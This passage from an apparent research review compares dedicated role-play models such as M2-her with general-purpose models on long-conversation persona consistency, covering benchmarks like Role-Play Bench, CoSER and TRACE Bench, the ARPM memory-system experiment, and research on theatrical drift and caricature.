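M2-her's lead is too large to be sampling luck, since its 95% confidence interval (83.6 to 85.7) does not overlap with any other model's. The lead also doesn't depend much on how the three areas are weighted. M2-her ranks fifth on Stories, behind two Gemini models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Doubao, but first in the other two areas. If the weights of those two areas stayed at a two-to-one ratio, Stories would have to make up about 77% of the total score before another model overtook M2-her.

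The Worlds area accounts for 6.7 of the 8 points by which M2-her beats Claude Opus 4.5. The published rankings give one Worlds score for both persona failures, such as contradicting the character's history, and glitches, such as mixed languages, so they don't show how much of the lead comes from keeping the persona.

The item closest to persona drift is out-of-character behaviour, which covers departures from the character's established personality. It is one of six items in Stories and makes up only about 4% of the overall score. On this item, Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly better than M2-her, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were only a point or two worse. The leading general-purpose models were about as good as M2-her at keeping a character's personality over 100 turns, at least according to this judge's scores.

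Claude lost most of its points on User Preferences because it wrote the user's words and actions. It scored 62.23 on the item that measures this and at least 97.88 on the other three. This is a fault in a companion app, but it isn't persona drift.

The settings for competing models also affect their scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.62 when set to think at length before replying and 71.19 when set to think less, a larger gap than M2-her's lead over GPT-5.1.

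As part of its case for the benchmark, MiniMax reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* that scores correlate strongly with engagement in its products, though it gives no correlation coefficient. Engagement is a sensible target for a companion app, but it may not reflect a stable persona, because users might also stay with a character who has drifted into one they like better.

### The decline after turn 20

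An overall score doesn't show whether a model's replies get worse during a conversation, so MiniMax compared the models' errors at different points. It found that most models' replies got worse and longer after turn 20, while M2-her's quality held steady and its replies stayed within users' preferred length for all 100 turns.

If each message counts as one turn, turn 20 is only about the character's tenth reply. This fits with what Luz de Araujo and colleagues found: persona ratings had dropped significantly by round 7 in task dialogues, though they held up far longer in interviews.

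This is the most direct evidence that a dedicated role-play model lasts longer, but it is limited. MiniMax charts the curves without giving the underlying numbers, and its released scores cover only whole conversations. Another team could check the result by rejudging the public dialogues section by section.

M2-her may also hold steady partly because MiniMax trained it to be brief, which leaves less room for errors. A general-purpose model might get some of the same benefit from a length limit in its prompt. When Kuaishou tested the ordinary Qwen3-8B for the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, it had to add such a limit to the system prompt because the model otherwise wrote far too much. With the limit, Qwen scored 97.8 for reply length, compared with 94.8 for M2-her. Those conversations were much shorter than 100 turns, so the model might not follow the instruction for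 that long. A fairer test over long conversations would give every model the same limit.

### Scenes from novels

CoSER is a collection of dialogues from 771 books, with a test built from them. The model acts out a scene, playing each character in turn, and a judge compares the result with the conversation in the book. Du and colleagues used 200 scenes of 20 rounds each. A "round" is probably one character's line, since a later paper describes the same format as 20 turns.

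The judge lists the flaws in each scene and rates their severity from 1 to 5. It does this separately for four areas: whether the story follows the original, whether the characters seem human, whether they match their profiles (character fidelity), and whether the conversation works as a story (storyline quality). The score in each area is

$$100 - 5\,(V - 0.3\,n)$$

limited to the range from 0 to 100, where $V$ is the total severity and $n$ is the number of rounds. In a 20-round scene, the first 6 points of severity are free. Suppose Marrow came from a novel and, in one scene, comforted the sailor (severity 4), mentioned penicillin (5) and spoke too politely three times (2 each). The total would be 15, and his character fidelity score would be $100 - 5 \times (15 - 6) = 55$.

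Du and colleagues ran 17 models on this test and reported the results alongside the models' Role-Play Bench scores. Eight of the models appear here. HER-RL is the final version of HER, and CoSER-70B is a Llama model trained on the CoSER dialogues.

| Model | CoSER average | Character fidelity | Storyline quality | Role-Play Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.43 | 58.45 | 63.24 | 76.62 |
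| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.80 | 58.34 | 62.49 | 75.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.10 | 60.13 | 65.35 | 80.63 |
| M2-her | 57.30 | 49.30 | 69.77 | 84.65 |
| HER-RL | 53.12 | 52.78 | 58.12 | 65.73 |
| CoSER-70B | 35.95 | 32.28 | 45.33 | 45.38 |
| GPT-4o | 27.69 | 22.90 | 38.90 | 66.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.86 | 15.52 | 30.56 | 50.76 |

M2-her had the best storyline quality of all 17 models, but six general-purpose models and both versions of HER beat it on character fidelity. Its fidelity score corresponds to about 16 points of severity per scene, compared with about 14 for GPT-5.1, or roughly one extra minor flaw per scene.

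The gap may have little to do with drift. The scenes come from famous books such as *Pride and Prejudice* and the Harry Potter series, which large general-purpose models probably know well. MiniMax trained M2-her mainly for characters that users invent. The judge also marks down reactions that differ from the book, even if they are plausible.

The two tests rank the 17 models in a moderately similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The tests differ in their characters, scoring rules and judges as well as in length, so M2-her's rise from sixth to first doesn't show that it performs better relative to the other models as conversations get longer.

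CoSER-70B, a specialised role-play model, beat GPT-4o on the test that matches its training data but lost to it by 21 points on Role-Play Bench. The two models had similarly poor scores for monotonous sentences and stalled dialogue. But CoSER-70B scored only 50 for avoiding abrupt plot turns, compared with 97 for GPT-4o, and 19 for staying in character, compared with 76. No other model in the table scored lower for staying in character. One possible reason is that its training conversations average about 13 lines, so it had little training in continuing past the point where a scene would normally end.

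HER-RL beat Qwen3-32B by 30 points on CoSER and by 15 on Role-Play Bench, where it scored 69 for staying in character and Qwen scored 30. Nearly all of that gain in staying in character came from imitating dialogues from novels. RL then raised the Worlds score from 47 to 59 but left the out-of-character score unchanged.

This is the closest thing to a same-model comparison over 100 turns, but it is unclear which version of Qwen the researchers tested. The paper's list of models calls it "Qwen3-32B-base", which normally means the version before assistant training, but the accompanying link leads to the assistant version. If the researchers used the base version, the comparison shows the effect of all of HER's training, and the assistant version with a good prompt might have scored much closer to HER.

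Another team's results point that way. *MemRole* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on its own set of 20-turn scenes from novels, with summaries of earlier scenes as the characters' memories. It scored the same four areas as CoSER, plus two for the use of memory and reasoning. HER-RL was less than 4 points ahead of Qwen3-32B (52.84 to 49.05) and slightly behind on character fidelity (42.64 to 43.62). The scenes and the judge were different too, so the Qwen version may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

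### A checklist for each character

Kuaishou's checklist test covers character sheets more thoroughly, with 5,498 items across 200 characters. An item fails if the character breaks it at any point, even after satisfying it earlier. The overall score is

$$0.45\,C + 0.05\,M + 0.10\,D + 0.25\,Q + 0.15\,L$$

where $C$ is the share of character items satisfied, $M$ is memory for a fact the user mentioned earlier, $D$ is variety, $Q$ is language quality and $L$ is reply length. Half of the score therefore has nothing to do with the character or the memory. These are nine of the 26 models that *TRACE Bench* ranks:

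| Rank | Model | Type | Overall | Character | Memory | Items satisfied, then broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemma 4 31B | General | 96.02 | 95.46 | 90.50 | 4 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | General | 95.30 | 94.42 | 92.00 | 5 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 94.72 | 94.68 | 86.00 | 7 |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7 | General | 93.88 | 94.00 | 88.50 | 12 |
| 9 | Ditto-8B | Role-play | 93.47 | 92.91 | 93.00 | 9 |
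| 13 | M2-her | Role-play | 91.03 | 87.82 | 79.00 | 18 |
| 14 | Qwen3-14B | General | 90.62 | 88.36 | 84.00 | 12 |
| 15 | HER-32B | Role-play | 89.12 | 85.21 | 73.50 | 49 |
| 17 | CoSER-70B | Role-play | 86.04 | 83.19 | 81.50 | 26 |

General-purpose models took the first eight places. M2-her scored below MiniMax's own general-purpose M2.7, by 6 points on the character items and almost 10 on memory. M2.7 is a later model in the same series, so the gap may reflect general progress more than any harm from role-play training. Ditto-8B, a small dedicated model, came close to the leaders and had the best memory score of all.

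KuaiRP is not in the ranking, but Kuaishou published its scores on each part of the test. Applying the ranking's formula to those scores gives the final 8-billion-parameter version 91.15, practically level with M2-her. On characters from the game world it was trained for, KuaiRP satisfied 92.1% of the character items and M2-her 89.2%. This advantage is modest, given standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.0 points over five runs.

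The last column of the table is this benchmark's closest measure of drift. Of the roughly 650 character items that M2-her failed, it had satisfied only 18 earlier in the conversation, so it failed most of them the first time the user tested them. The count probably misses some drift, because the user has little reason to return to an item once the character has satisfied it. Even so, in conversations of a few dozen messages, following the character sheet from the start seems to matter more than continuing to follow it.

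The results also depend on how hard the user tests the model. Kuaishou studied which questions had exposed failures, taught the simulated user to ask more of that kind, and ran the test again with the same checklists. Every model scored lower on the character items. GPT-5.5 fell by 3.6 points, M2-her by 7.5 and HER by 12.

### What nobody asks the character

In self-play, the user may never bring up most of a character sheet. To check this, *TRACE Bench* made checklists totaling 1,112 items for the characters in 95 of M2-her's released Role-Play Bench dialogues, then looked for evidence of each item.

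| Messages so far | Items tested in self-play | Items tested by the checklist user |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| 25 | 58.0% | 84.4% |
| 65 | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| 102 | 73.7% | n/a |

More than a quarter of the items never came up in the self-play dialogues, which revealed 24 failures, compared with 185 when a user actively worked through the list. In one dialogue, which MiniMax's judge gave an average score of 99.5, the user never asked about the character's mafia secrets or hidden identity because the conversation turned to a side story about an old photograph.

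Every English dialogue gives the user the same name, description and first line, "look at you". This probably doesn't help, because the story has little to build on from the user's side.

Kuaishou sells a competing approach, but the point is sound, because Marrow can't get the number of fingers on his hand wrong if nobody asks about it. A high Role-Play Bench score means a model made few visible mistakes in the conversation it created for itself. However, covering a whole character sheet is a different goal from testing endurance. To measure drift, a user would have to return to the same items at turns 10, 50 and 90, and neither benchmark is designed to do that.

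### Who plays the user and who does the judging

Self-play could favour M2-her in another way. MiniMax built it to suggest replies for users to send, so it can write the user's side naturally, while other models had to do so from a prompt. A model that writes dull user turns will give its own character less to respond to.

MiniMax responds that it refined the other models' prompts using the behaviour of real users, and that it got similar results with a fixed user model. Using a fixed user model is the right check, but MiniMax doesn't name that model or report the scores, so readers can't tell whether M2-her's lead shrank.

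Kuaishou published a fuller version of the same check on its own test. It tested six models with each of three different models playing the user. The six ranked in the same order each time, although one model's score moved by almost 6 points. This supports MiniMax's claim that rankings can stay the same when a different model plays the user, but M2-her was not among the six and the conversations were shorter.

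The model judges agree reasonably well with people. In Du and colleagues' study, two experts and the judge agreed 81.5% of the time. On Kuaishou's checklists, the test's result matched the majority of seven annotators on 93% of 600 items. The higher figure makes sense because judging whether a character satisfied one requirement is easier than rating a whole scene. This agreement shows that the judges detect real faults, but the benchmark's designers still choose which faults to count.

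Those designers usually have a model of their own to promote. MiniMax's model, for example, ranks first on MiniMax's own benchmark. The paper on HER doesn't independently confirm MiniMax's results, since some of its authors work for MiniMax and it repeats the Role-Play Bench score that MiniMax published for M2-her. But it also reports mediocre character fidelity for M2-her on CoSER, and a company would have no reason to understate its own model's performance. MiniMax has released dialogues and scores but not its judging scripts, so outsiders can read the conversations but can't reproduce the scores exactly.

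### Scores for newer models

The general-purpose models near the top of Role-Play Bench are about a year old, and no one appears to have published 100-turn scores for newer ones. The best available substitute is Li and colleagues' 20-turn test from November 2026, in which GPT-5.5 scored the scenes.

| Model | Type | Average | Character fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 72.49 | 69.84 |
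| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 66.58 | 63.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 66.39 | 61.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 64.45 | 57.95 |
| MemRole-32B | Role-play | 64.25 | 56.73 |
| HER-RL | Role-play | 52.84 | 42.64 |
| CoSER-70B | Role-play | 51.54 | 47.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 49.05 | 43.62 |

The researchers trained their own model, MemRole-32B, from Qwen3-32B to work out how a character's past should affect the present decision. It scored 15 points higher than Qwen3-32B and matched GPT-5.4, a far more expensive kind of model to build. Its training and test scenes came from different books in the same collection of novels. Human readers of 100 test samples also preferred it to HER-RL, CoSER-70B and the original Qwen.

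Claude Opus 4.6 was still ahead of every dedicated model, by 8 points overall and 13 on character fidelity. The researchers did not test M2-her. The test's "long-horizon" memories are summaries of earlier chapters that the model receives at the start, so it measures how well a model uses a character's past in a short scene. It is still unknown whether the newer general-purpose models would also avoid the decline that MiniMax found after turn 20.

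## A role-play model tested with an external memory

A months-long conversation will eventually outgrow any context window, so a companion app can't keep sending all of it to the model. The app can instead save past dialogue in an external memory and retrieve only the parts relevant to the next reply. This might also help the model stay in character, because the prompt stays short and the character description makes up more of it.

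In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested ten models with a memory system they call ARPM (Analysis-Based Role-Playing with Memory). M2-her, which ranks first on its maker's 100-turn benchmark, got the lowest score they report. Their paper is the main source for the claim that role-play models drift theatrically.

### How ARPM answers a question

ARPM has a knowledge store for fairly stable background material, such as documents about the character's work, and a dialogue store for what the user and the character have said, including any corrections. With a single store, it could retrieve an old document that resembled the question instead of something the user said five minutes ago.

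Suppose the sailor asks Silas Marrow how many bottles of laudanum are left. ARPM would proceed as follows:

1. The software labels the question with the names of the user and the character, then searches both stores.
2. In the knowledge store, it runs two searches. Vector search represents each text as a list of numbers and finds passages with a similar meaning. Keyword search, using a method called BM25, favours passages that share rare words with the question, such as "laudanum".
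3. In the dialogue store, it looks for earlier exchanges with a similar meaning.
4. It lowers the scores of older material and keeps the best results, typically five from the knowledge store and ten from the dialogue store.
5. It puts the results into the prompt in chronological order and in their original wording, along with the date of the latest round.
6. The model writes an analysis block between special tags. There it decides what kind of evidence the question needs, checks the retrieved passages and ties its answer to a source.
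7. The model writes the character's reply between a second pair of tags.
8. The software saves the question, the evidence, the analysis and the reply, so that later rounds can retrieve them.

To merge the two searches in step 2, the software gives each passage $d$ the score

$$s(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_i(d) + 1}$$

where $\text{rank}_i(d)$ is the passage's position in search $i$. If positions count from 0, a passage that comes third in both searches scores 2/63, or 0.0317. That narrowly beats a passage that comes first in one search and tenth in the other (1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307).

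The model performs only steps 6 and 7. Even when the memory has found the right passage, the model can still fail by misreading the evidence or not following the format.

### How old memories lose weight

ARPM measures the age of a memory both in rounds and in hours. Each measure gives a weight that shrinks exponentially:

$$w_{\text{round}} = e^{-\Delta r/20}, \qquad w_{\text{clock}} = e^{-\Delta h/168}$$

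Here $\Delta r$ is the number of rounds since the memory was created, $\Delta h$ is the number of hours since then, and 168 hours is one week. The software multiplies the memory's relevance score by both weights. The weight based on rounds halves every 14 rounds, and the weight based on hours halves about every five days.

Suppose it is now round 90. At round 30, two days ago, Marrow said he had six bottles. At round 88, an hour ago, he mentioned one had smashed in the storm. The older remark matches the sailor's question more closely, so it starts with the higher relevance score.

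| Memory | Relevance | Weight for rounds | Weight for hours | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 30: "I've six bottles" | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.751 | 0.034 |
| Round 88: "One smashed in the storm" | 0.60 | 0.905 | 0.994 | 0.540 |

The newer remark now scores 16 times higher. Both remarks will probably still be in the prompt unless many other exchanges match the question. Their chronological order should help the model infer that five bottles remain.

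The same formula works badly for secrets and promises. If the sailor confessed to a killing at round 3, the confession has only 1.3% of its original weight by round 90, even before the software factors in the hours elapsed. Ten exchanges from the last 73 rounds, each half as relevant, would be enough to push it out of the prompt. Facts that must never fade, such as Marrow's missing fingers, are safer in the system prompt.

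Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MOOM*, describe a memory system for role-play that tracks the plot and the character in separate branches. It limits its size with a different forgetting mechanism, based on a psychological theory that memories compete with and inhibit one another. They also collected Chinese role-play dialogues averaging 600 turns. At that length, ARPM's round weight for the opening scenes would be close to zero.

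### What each part contributes

Zhao and colleagues switched off parts of ARPM to see what each did. The full system answered every test question correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.7% without retrieval from the dialogue store and to 80% without keyword search, which the system needed to find a specific correction or definition. Removing the time weights did not immediately produce wrong answers, but the timing of events became more confused in the model's analysis.

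These tests were probably small. The paper mentions 20 rounds for two versions of the full system, but a result of 66.7% isn't possible with 20 questions, so at least one test used a different number of questions, which the paper doesn't give.

None of the reported tests removes only the analysis block. This gap matters because that block is the part M2-her most clearly failed to produce. Li and colleagues, who built the *MemRole* model, offer some indirect evidence that such a step helps. They asked an ordinary Qwen3-32B to think about the scene, the relevant memories and its strategy before replying, and its score for using memories rose from 45.9 to 51.6 without further training. General step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 48.5, which accounts for about half of that gain.

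ARPM also coped well with irrelevant material. On a set of 50 questions, the project's automatic scoring gave it 54% when the knowledge store held about five parts noise to one part useful text, and 44% when it held more than 200 parts noise to one. After checking by hand whether the evidence in the prompt supported each answer, the researchers raised these scores to 100% and 80%. They argue that the automatic scoring missed answers the model found lower in the list of results. That is plausible, but all 41 of their changes favoured the system, and they report no measure of agreement between reviewers.

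### Ten models in sequence

The main experiment tested whether a persona can persist through a change of model. Zhao and colleagues passed a long interaction, 183 rounds in total, from one model to the next. It started with six large general-purpose models (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM, GPT-5.5 and Kimi), then moved to two small ones, Qwen2.5-7B and then Qwen3-8B, followed by LongCat-Flash and finally M2-her. The software periodically cleared the context, so each model had to continue from the external memory. The researchers also added 5.1 million Chinese characters of text from novels to the knowledge store as noise.

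The large general-purpose models used at the start did well. They maintained the tone, the character's occupation, the forms of address and the tasks in progress, and could place events in time, for instance recognising that somebody had eaten wontons the day before. This suggests that a persona can persist when the model is replaced if its memory is stored externally, which would be useful to companies whose users notice model changes.

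Results became much less even towards the end of the sequence. "Reasonableness" in the table appears among the statistics on the analysis block.

| Model | Reasonableness | Missing analysis tags | Missing response tags | Repairs | Average analysis length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early general models | Mostly 82 to 93 | n/a | n/a | n/a | About 75 for GLM and Kimi |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 4 | n/a |
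| Qwen3-8B | 68 | Some | Some | Some | n/a |
| LongCat-Flash | 91 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 203.6 |
| M2-her | 24 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 45.2 |

Zhao and colleagues also report that M2-her showed severe theatrical drift and, later, hallucinations. They conclude that better role-play does not make a model better at keeping a persona over time, and that general-purpose models are often more likely to follow a shared format and stick to the evidence.

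### What the researchers counted and what they judged

The counts of missing tags and repairs are the most reliable results, because a program can produce them without judging the writing. But they are not three separate failures. For both M2-her and Qwen2.5-7B, the number of repairs equals the number of missing response tags, which suggests that a missing response tag triggers a repair.

The paper doesn't report how many rounds each model played, so the counts can't be turned into rates. If the rounds were split evenly, each model would have played about 18, and M2-her would have omitted the analysis tags in 44% of its replies and the response tags in half. Even then, it would not be clearly worse than Qwen2.5-7B, because if both models were equally likely to omit the response tags, a difference at least as large as 9 omissions against 4 would occur about one time in six.

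M2-her probably broke the format more often than is normal for ARPM. In the system's logs of long conversations, about 85 to 95% of replies contain the analysis tags. M2-her left the tags out of 8 replies, so it would have needed at least 54 rounds, or about 30% of the whole test, to stay within that range.

The reasonableness score is harder to interpret. Reviewers graded samples from A to E without knowing which model had written them, but the paper doesn't explain how grades became numbers like 24 and 91. It says models helped with some of the scoring. It also doesn't say how replies without an analysis block were scored. If they received zero, the score of 24 partly counts the missing tags again. In that case, the analysis blocks M2-her wrote would average 43 with 18 rounds, or 72 with 12 rounds, which is higher than Qwen3-8B's overall score.

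Zhao and colleagues give no separate count, scoring rule or sample replies for theatrical drift or the later hallucinations. A reader can't tell whether M2-her made grand speeches, added too many gestures or wrote more vividly than the models before it. The paper attributes M2-her's instability mainly to how the model handles the format, a problem that could occur without any theatricality.

The hallucinations could also follow from the missing checks. Suppose Marrow skips the analysis and says that nine bottles are left. ARPM saves that reply, and in the next round it is among the newest and most heavily weighted memories. Marrow could then treat the invented number as evidence. This would happen to any model that skipped the check, whatever its training.

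### Other explanations for M2-her's score

M2-her was the only dedicated role-play model in the test. The test included no general-purpose MiniMax model for comparison, which matters because MiniMax's models may be weak at this kind of task even without role-play training. In the test by Li and colleagues, the general-purpose MiniMax-M2.5 scored 41.2 for its use of memories, slightly below the much smaller Qwen3-8B at 42.0. But on Kuaishou's checklists, the later MiniMax-M2.7 remembered more than M2-her did. A model can also break down in ARPM without any role-play training, as Qwen2.5-7B did.

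The fixed order is another problem, since each model inherited a different past and presumably answered different questions. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much an inherited past can matter. They tested every pairing of nine models, with one model writing the early replies and another writing only the last. The effect of a switch from model A to model B is

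$$\Delta_{A \to B} = s_{A \to B} - s_{B \to B}$$

where $s_{A \to B}$ is B's score after a history written by A, and $s_{B \to B}$ is its score after its own history. In a three-turn test that added new format and content rules at each turn, the effect ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. GPT-5-nano gained the most, after taking over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a model which follows the rules sets a pattern for its successor.

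ARPM measured M2-her only when it took over from LongCat-Flash, never when it continued its own conversation, so the effect of the switch is unknown. Coming after LongCat-Flash may have helped M2-her, since LongCat-Flash had been following the format well. The poor replies from Qwen2.5-7B were still in the memory, but if the rounds were split evenly between the models, those replies would have been 36 to 54 rounds old when M2-her took over, and the round weight would have cut their scores by at least 83%.

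The order is more likely to have hurt Qwen3-8B, which came directly after Qwen2.5-7B. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, found that a weaker model's record of its work can hold back a stronger successor. When the stronger model took over with the full record, it closed only 47% of the quality gap between the two Claude models and 36% of the gap between the two GPT models. When it received the edited files but not the record, it closed 64% and 84%. A stronger model's record, however, helped a weaker successor. Coding is very different from role-play, but this is another reason to expect that LongCat-Flash left M2-her a useful history.

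An unfamiliar format is a more convincing explanation. MiniMax's *Chat Model*, the documentation page for M2-her, describes special message types for the user's persona, the scene's name and sample dialogue. It recommends supplying one to three sample exchanges and keeping the complete conversation history. ARPM periodically cleared that history, removing recent replies that might have helped M2-her stay in character. Zhao and colleagues do not mention using the special message types or giving M2-her sample replies with the right tags. Other models had written some of the retrieved dialogue.

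MiniMax also trained M2-her to keep its replies short, which may have contributed to the low score. An analysis block is extra text that a companion app's users would not normally want to see. This training could explain why M2-her's analysis averaged only 45 characters, but it does not fully explain the score, because GLM and Kimi scored 82 to 83 with about 75 characters. M2-her's output limit is an unlikely cause, because it allows up to 2,048 tokens per reply, far more than ARPM's short analysis required.

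The noise in the knowledge store may also have affected M2-her more than the others. The noise came from novels, and a model trained to continue stories could easily mistake a stray passage for part of the scene. A general-purpose assistant may be more likely to treat it as a document to check. Nobody has tested this, but repeating the experiment with noise from technical manuals would be an easy way to do so.

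A better test would give M2-her and a general-purpose model from the same MiniMax generation the same saved memory and the same questions, with enough rounds to compare rates. Each model would play once with plain instructions and once with three sample replies in the correct format. If M2-her caught up after seeing the samples, the problem would be unfamiliarity with the format. Outside researchers can't check the original result directly, because the paper lists the availability of its data and code as "Not applicable".

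M2-her often failed to produce the markup that one demanding memory system required, and its handling of the evidence received poor ratings. This is a reason for developers to test a role-play model with the memory software they will use. Zhao and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than the existing evidence supports. The experiment does not show that role-play training caused the failure, or that M2-her would lose a persona sooner than a general-purpose model in an ordinary conversation.

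### Role-play models that do benefit from memory

Other experiments show that role-play training does not generally prevent a model from using an external memory. The 20-turn test by Li and colleagues separately scores how well a model uses its memories and whether the character's behaviour follows sensibly from its past.

| Model | Type | Use of memories | Consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
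| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 44.45 | 41.04 |
| CoSER-70B | Role-play, built on Llama | 47.62 | 51.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 45.93 | 54.38 |
| HER-RL | Role-play, built on Qwen | 53.93 | 57.34 |
| MemRole-32B | Role-play, built on Qwen | 72.98 | 71.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 72.95 | 80.02 |

All three role-play models used memories better than the general-purpose model in the same family, and MemRole-32B matched Claude Opus 4.6 on this measure. MemRole-32B learned to write a hidden plan before each reply, selecting the relevant memories and working out how they affect the character, which is similar to what ARPM requires in its analysis block. In the smaller 8-billion-parameter version, removing the memory step from the plan lowered the combined score for memory and reasoning from 54.8 to 44.7. A role-play model can evidently learn to check its memories before replying, although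 this test did not require visible tags and was much shorter than ARPM's.

A character-chat agent can benefit from memory without learning a new format. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, tested ByteDance's Doubao character-chat agent on questions about long conversation histories. A separate model read each history in advance and wrote the memories, so Doubao only had to read the retrieved text and reply. The researchers do not describe how ByteDance trained Doubao, so it may not be a dedicated role-play model in the same sense as M2-her.

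Without a memory, Doubao's replies averaged 3.76 out of 5. With eight existing memory systems, the average rose to between 3.94 and 4.01. The informativeness score improved the most, from 3.65 to between 4.05 and 4.10. Character consistency rose only from 4.08 to between 4.13 and 4.19, which suggests that supplying facts does more to make replies informative than to keep them in character.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because ordinary systems store neutral facts. Their system, DualMem, also stores what each fact means to the character. For Marrow, an ordinary memory might record that the sailor has asked for laudanum three times. DualMem might add, "The boy is getting a taste for it," linked to the exchanges that support this view. After training, DualMem raised Doubao's average to 4.16 and its character consistency to 4.37.

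DualMem also held up better with longer histories. When the researchers lengthened the histories from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, replies based on the ordinary systems got steadily worse, while those based on DualMem still averaged 4.12 at the longest length. The researchers tested individual answers after a prepared history, so this shows that the memory remained useful, but not that Doubao would have stayed in character throughout a conversation of that length.

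Storing interpretations risks preserving wrong ones. In one example, a counsellor's client, Ms. Zhang, had stopped going to choir after treatment for tuberculosis, and her neighbours were avoiding her. The version of DualMem trained with SFT led the agent to suspect depression and suggest medication. A separate version trained with RL led it to the intended explanation, that she feared how people saw her. With no memory, the agent made up a detail about her talking to the television.

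A developer who likes M2-her's writing could divide the work in ARPM in a similar way. A general-purpose model would write the analysis, and M2-her would receive only its conclusion and the recent dialogue. For the sailor's question, the general-purpose model would work out that five bottles are left, and M2-her would only have to write Marrow's reply saying so. Neither team tested M2-her in this arrangement, but M2-her would no longer have to do the task it most clearly failed.

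## Theatrical drift and its possible causes in training

Zhao and colleagues reported severe theatrical drift in M2-her but published no measurement of it and no sample replies. Nobody can check such a report without first deciding what counts as theatrical.

### What a transcript would show

Suppose Silas Marrow's strongest trait is that he guards the laudanum. At three points in a long conversation, the sailor asks him whether to keep a bandage dry.

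| Round | Marrow's reply | Words in stage directions | Exclamation marks | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two bells. Aye, dry. Change the cloth on Sunday. | 0 of 9 | 0 | Yes |
| 45 | Six bells. (taps the lid of the medicine chest) Keep it dry. And keep your eyes off my laudanum. | 7 of 19 | 0 | Yes |
| 90 | Eight bells! (hunches over the chest, eight fingers white on the lid) The laudanum! Always the laudanum! Not one drop while I draw breath! | 10 of 24 | 4 | No |

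The last reply would pass many consistency tests. It opens with the bells, gives Marrow the right number of fingers, and has him protect the laudanum and comfort nobody. But the sailor didn't ask about laudanum, and the reply doesn't tell him what to do with his bandage.

A program could measure most of the signs in this example: emotive words and exclamation marks, the share of each reply taken up by stage directions, and catchphrases that the character sheet doesn't require. A model judge could decide whether each reply answered the question. Any one sign can have another cause. For example, a character might reasonably shout during a storm at sea. Theatrical drift is the better explanation if several signs increase together when the model gets the same test question after longer and longer stretches of saved conversation.

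A judge also has to distinguish the wrong emotion from the right emotion at too high an intensity. *Speech-DRAME* (2025), a framework for evaluating spoken role-play, has raters first score whether an emotion fits the character and situation, then score its intensity only if it fits reasonably well. Marrow's anger about the laudanum might fit both but be too intense.

### Caricature in single answers

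Research on exaggerated personas mostly comes from social science, where researchers use language models to imitate survey respondents. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as an answer that is recognisably the persona's and exaggerates the persona's defining features at the expense of the topic. They first check whether a classifier can tell the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". If it can, they measure exaggeration as

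$$E = \frac{c_{\text{persona, topic}} - c_{\text{topic}}}{c_{\text{persona}} - c_{\text{topic}}}$$

Each $c$ is the average similarity between a set of answers and a direction that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. The three sets come from the persona discussing the topic, an unspecified person discussing the topic, and the persona with no topic. An $E$ of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as an unspecified person would, and an $E$ of 1 means it answers as though it had been given no topic. If $c$ is −0.2 for the unspecified person on bandages, 0.3 for Marrow with no topic, and 0.2 for Marrow on bandages, then $E$ is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

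In one example, GPT-4 had to write about computers and electronics. It discussed the topic when writing as a "person" but focused on identity when writing as a "nonbinary person". Simulations of political and marginalised groups were especially prone to caricature, as were simulations on general, uncontroversial topics.

The two-step definition reveals a weakness in tests that score a model on how recognisable it is, because a caricature is easy to recognise. Merrill and Srivastava found that many of their fine-tuned speakers became easier to identify as a simulated meeting went on. The speakers may have been settling into character, but exaggeration would also have made them easier for the classifier to identify.

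Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, traced exaggeration to particular lines in a persona. They turned answers from a US election survey into descriptions such as "You are a strong Democrat", then asked each persona to rate its warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was 15 points wider than among the real respondents. The personas also assigned every good trait on a list to their own party and every bad one to the other.

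Removing the lines about whom the persona loved and hated reduced the warmth gap to the survey's level, but the judgements of character softened only when the researchers also removed the party label. Adding a line about loving or hating soccer did not make the answers less partisan. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a model treats every line of a persona as an instruction that always applies, whereas a real Democrat doesn't think about the party for most of the day. If they are right, the line about laudanum on Marrow's sheet could likewise lead the model to bring up laudanum when asked about bandages.

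Personas can also overreact to what they read. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested how the framing of a news story changed opinions. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations in people and 0.64 in personas that Qwen played from demographic descriptions. The effects followed a similar pattern across stories in both groups, so the personas differed from people mainly in how strongly they reacted.

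All of this exaggeration appeared in single answers from general-purpose models prompted with a persona, so it can occur without role-play training or a long conversation. Some of it may be welcome in fiction, where readers expect a pirate to be more exaggerated than real pirates were.

### Does exaggeration grow with length?

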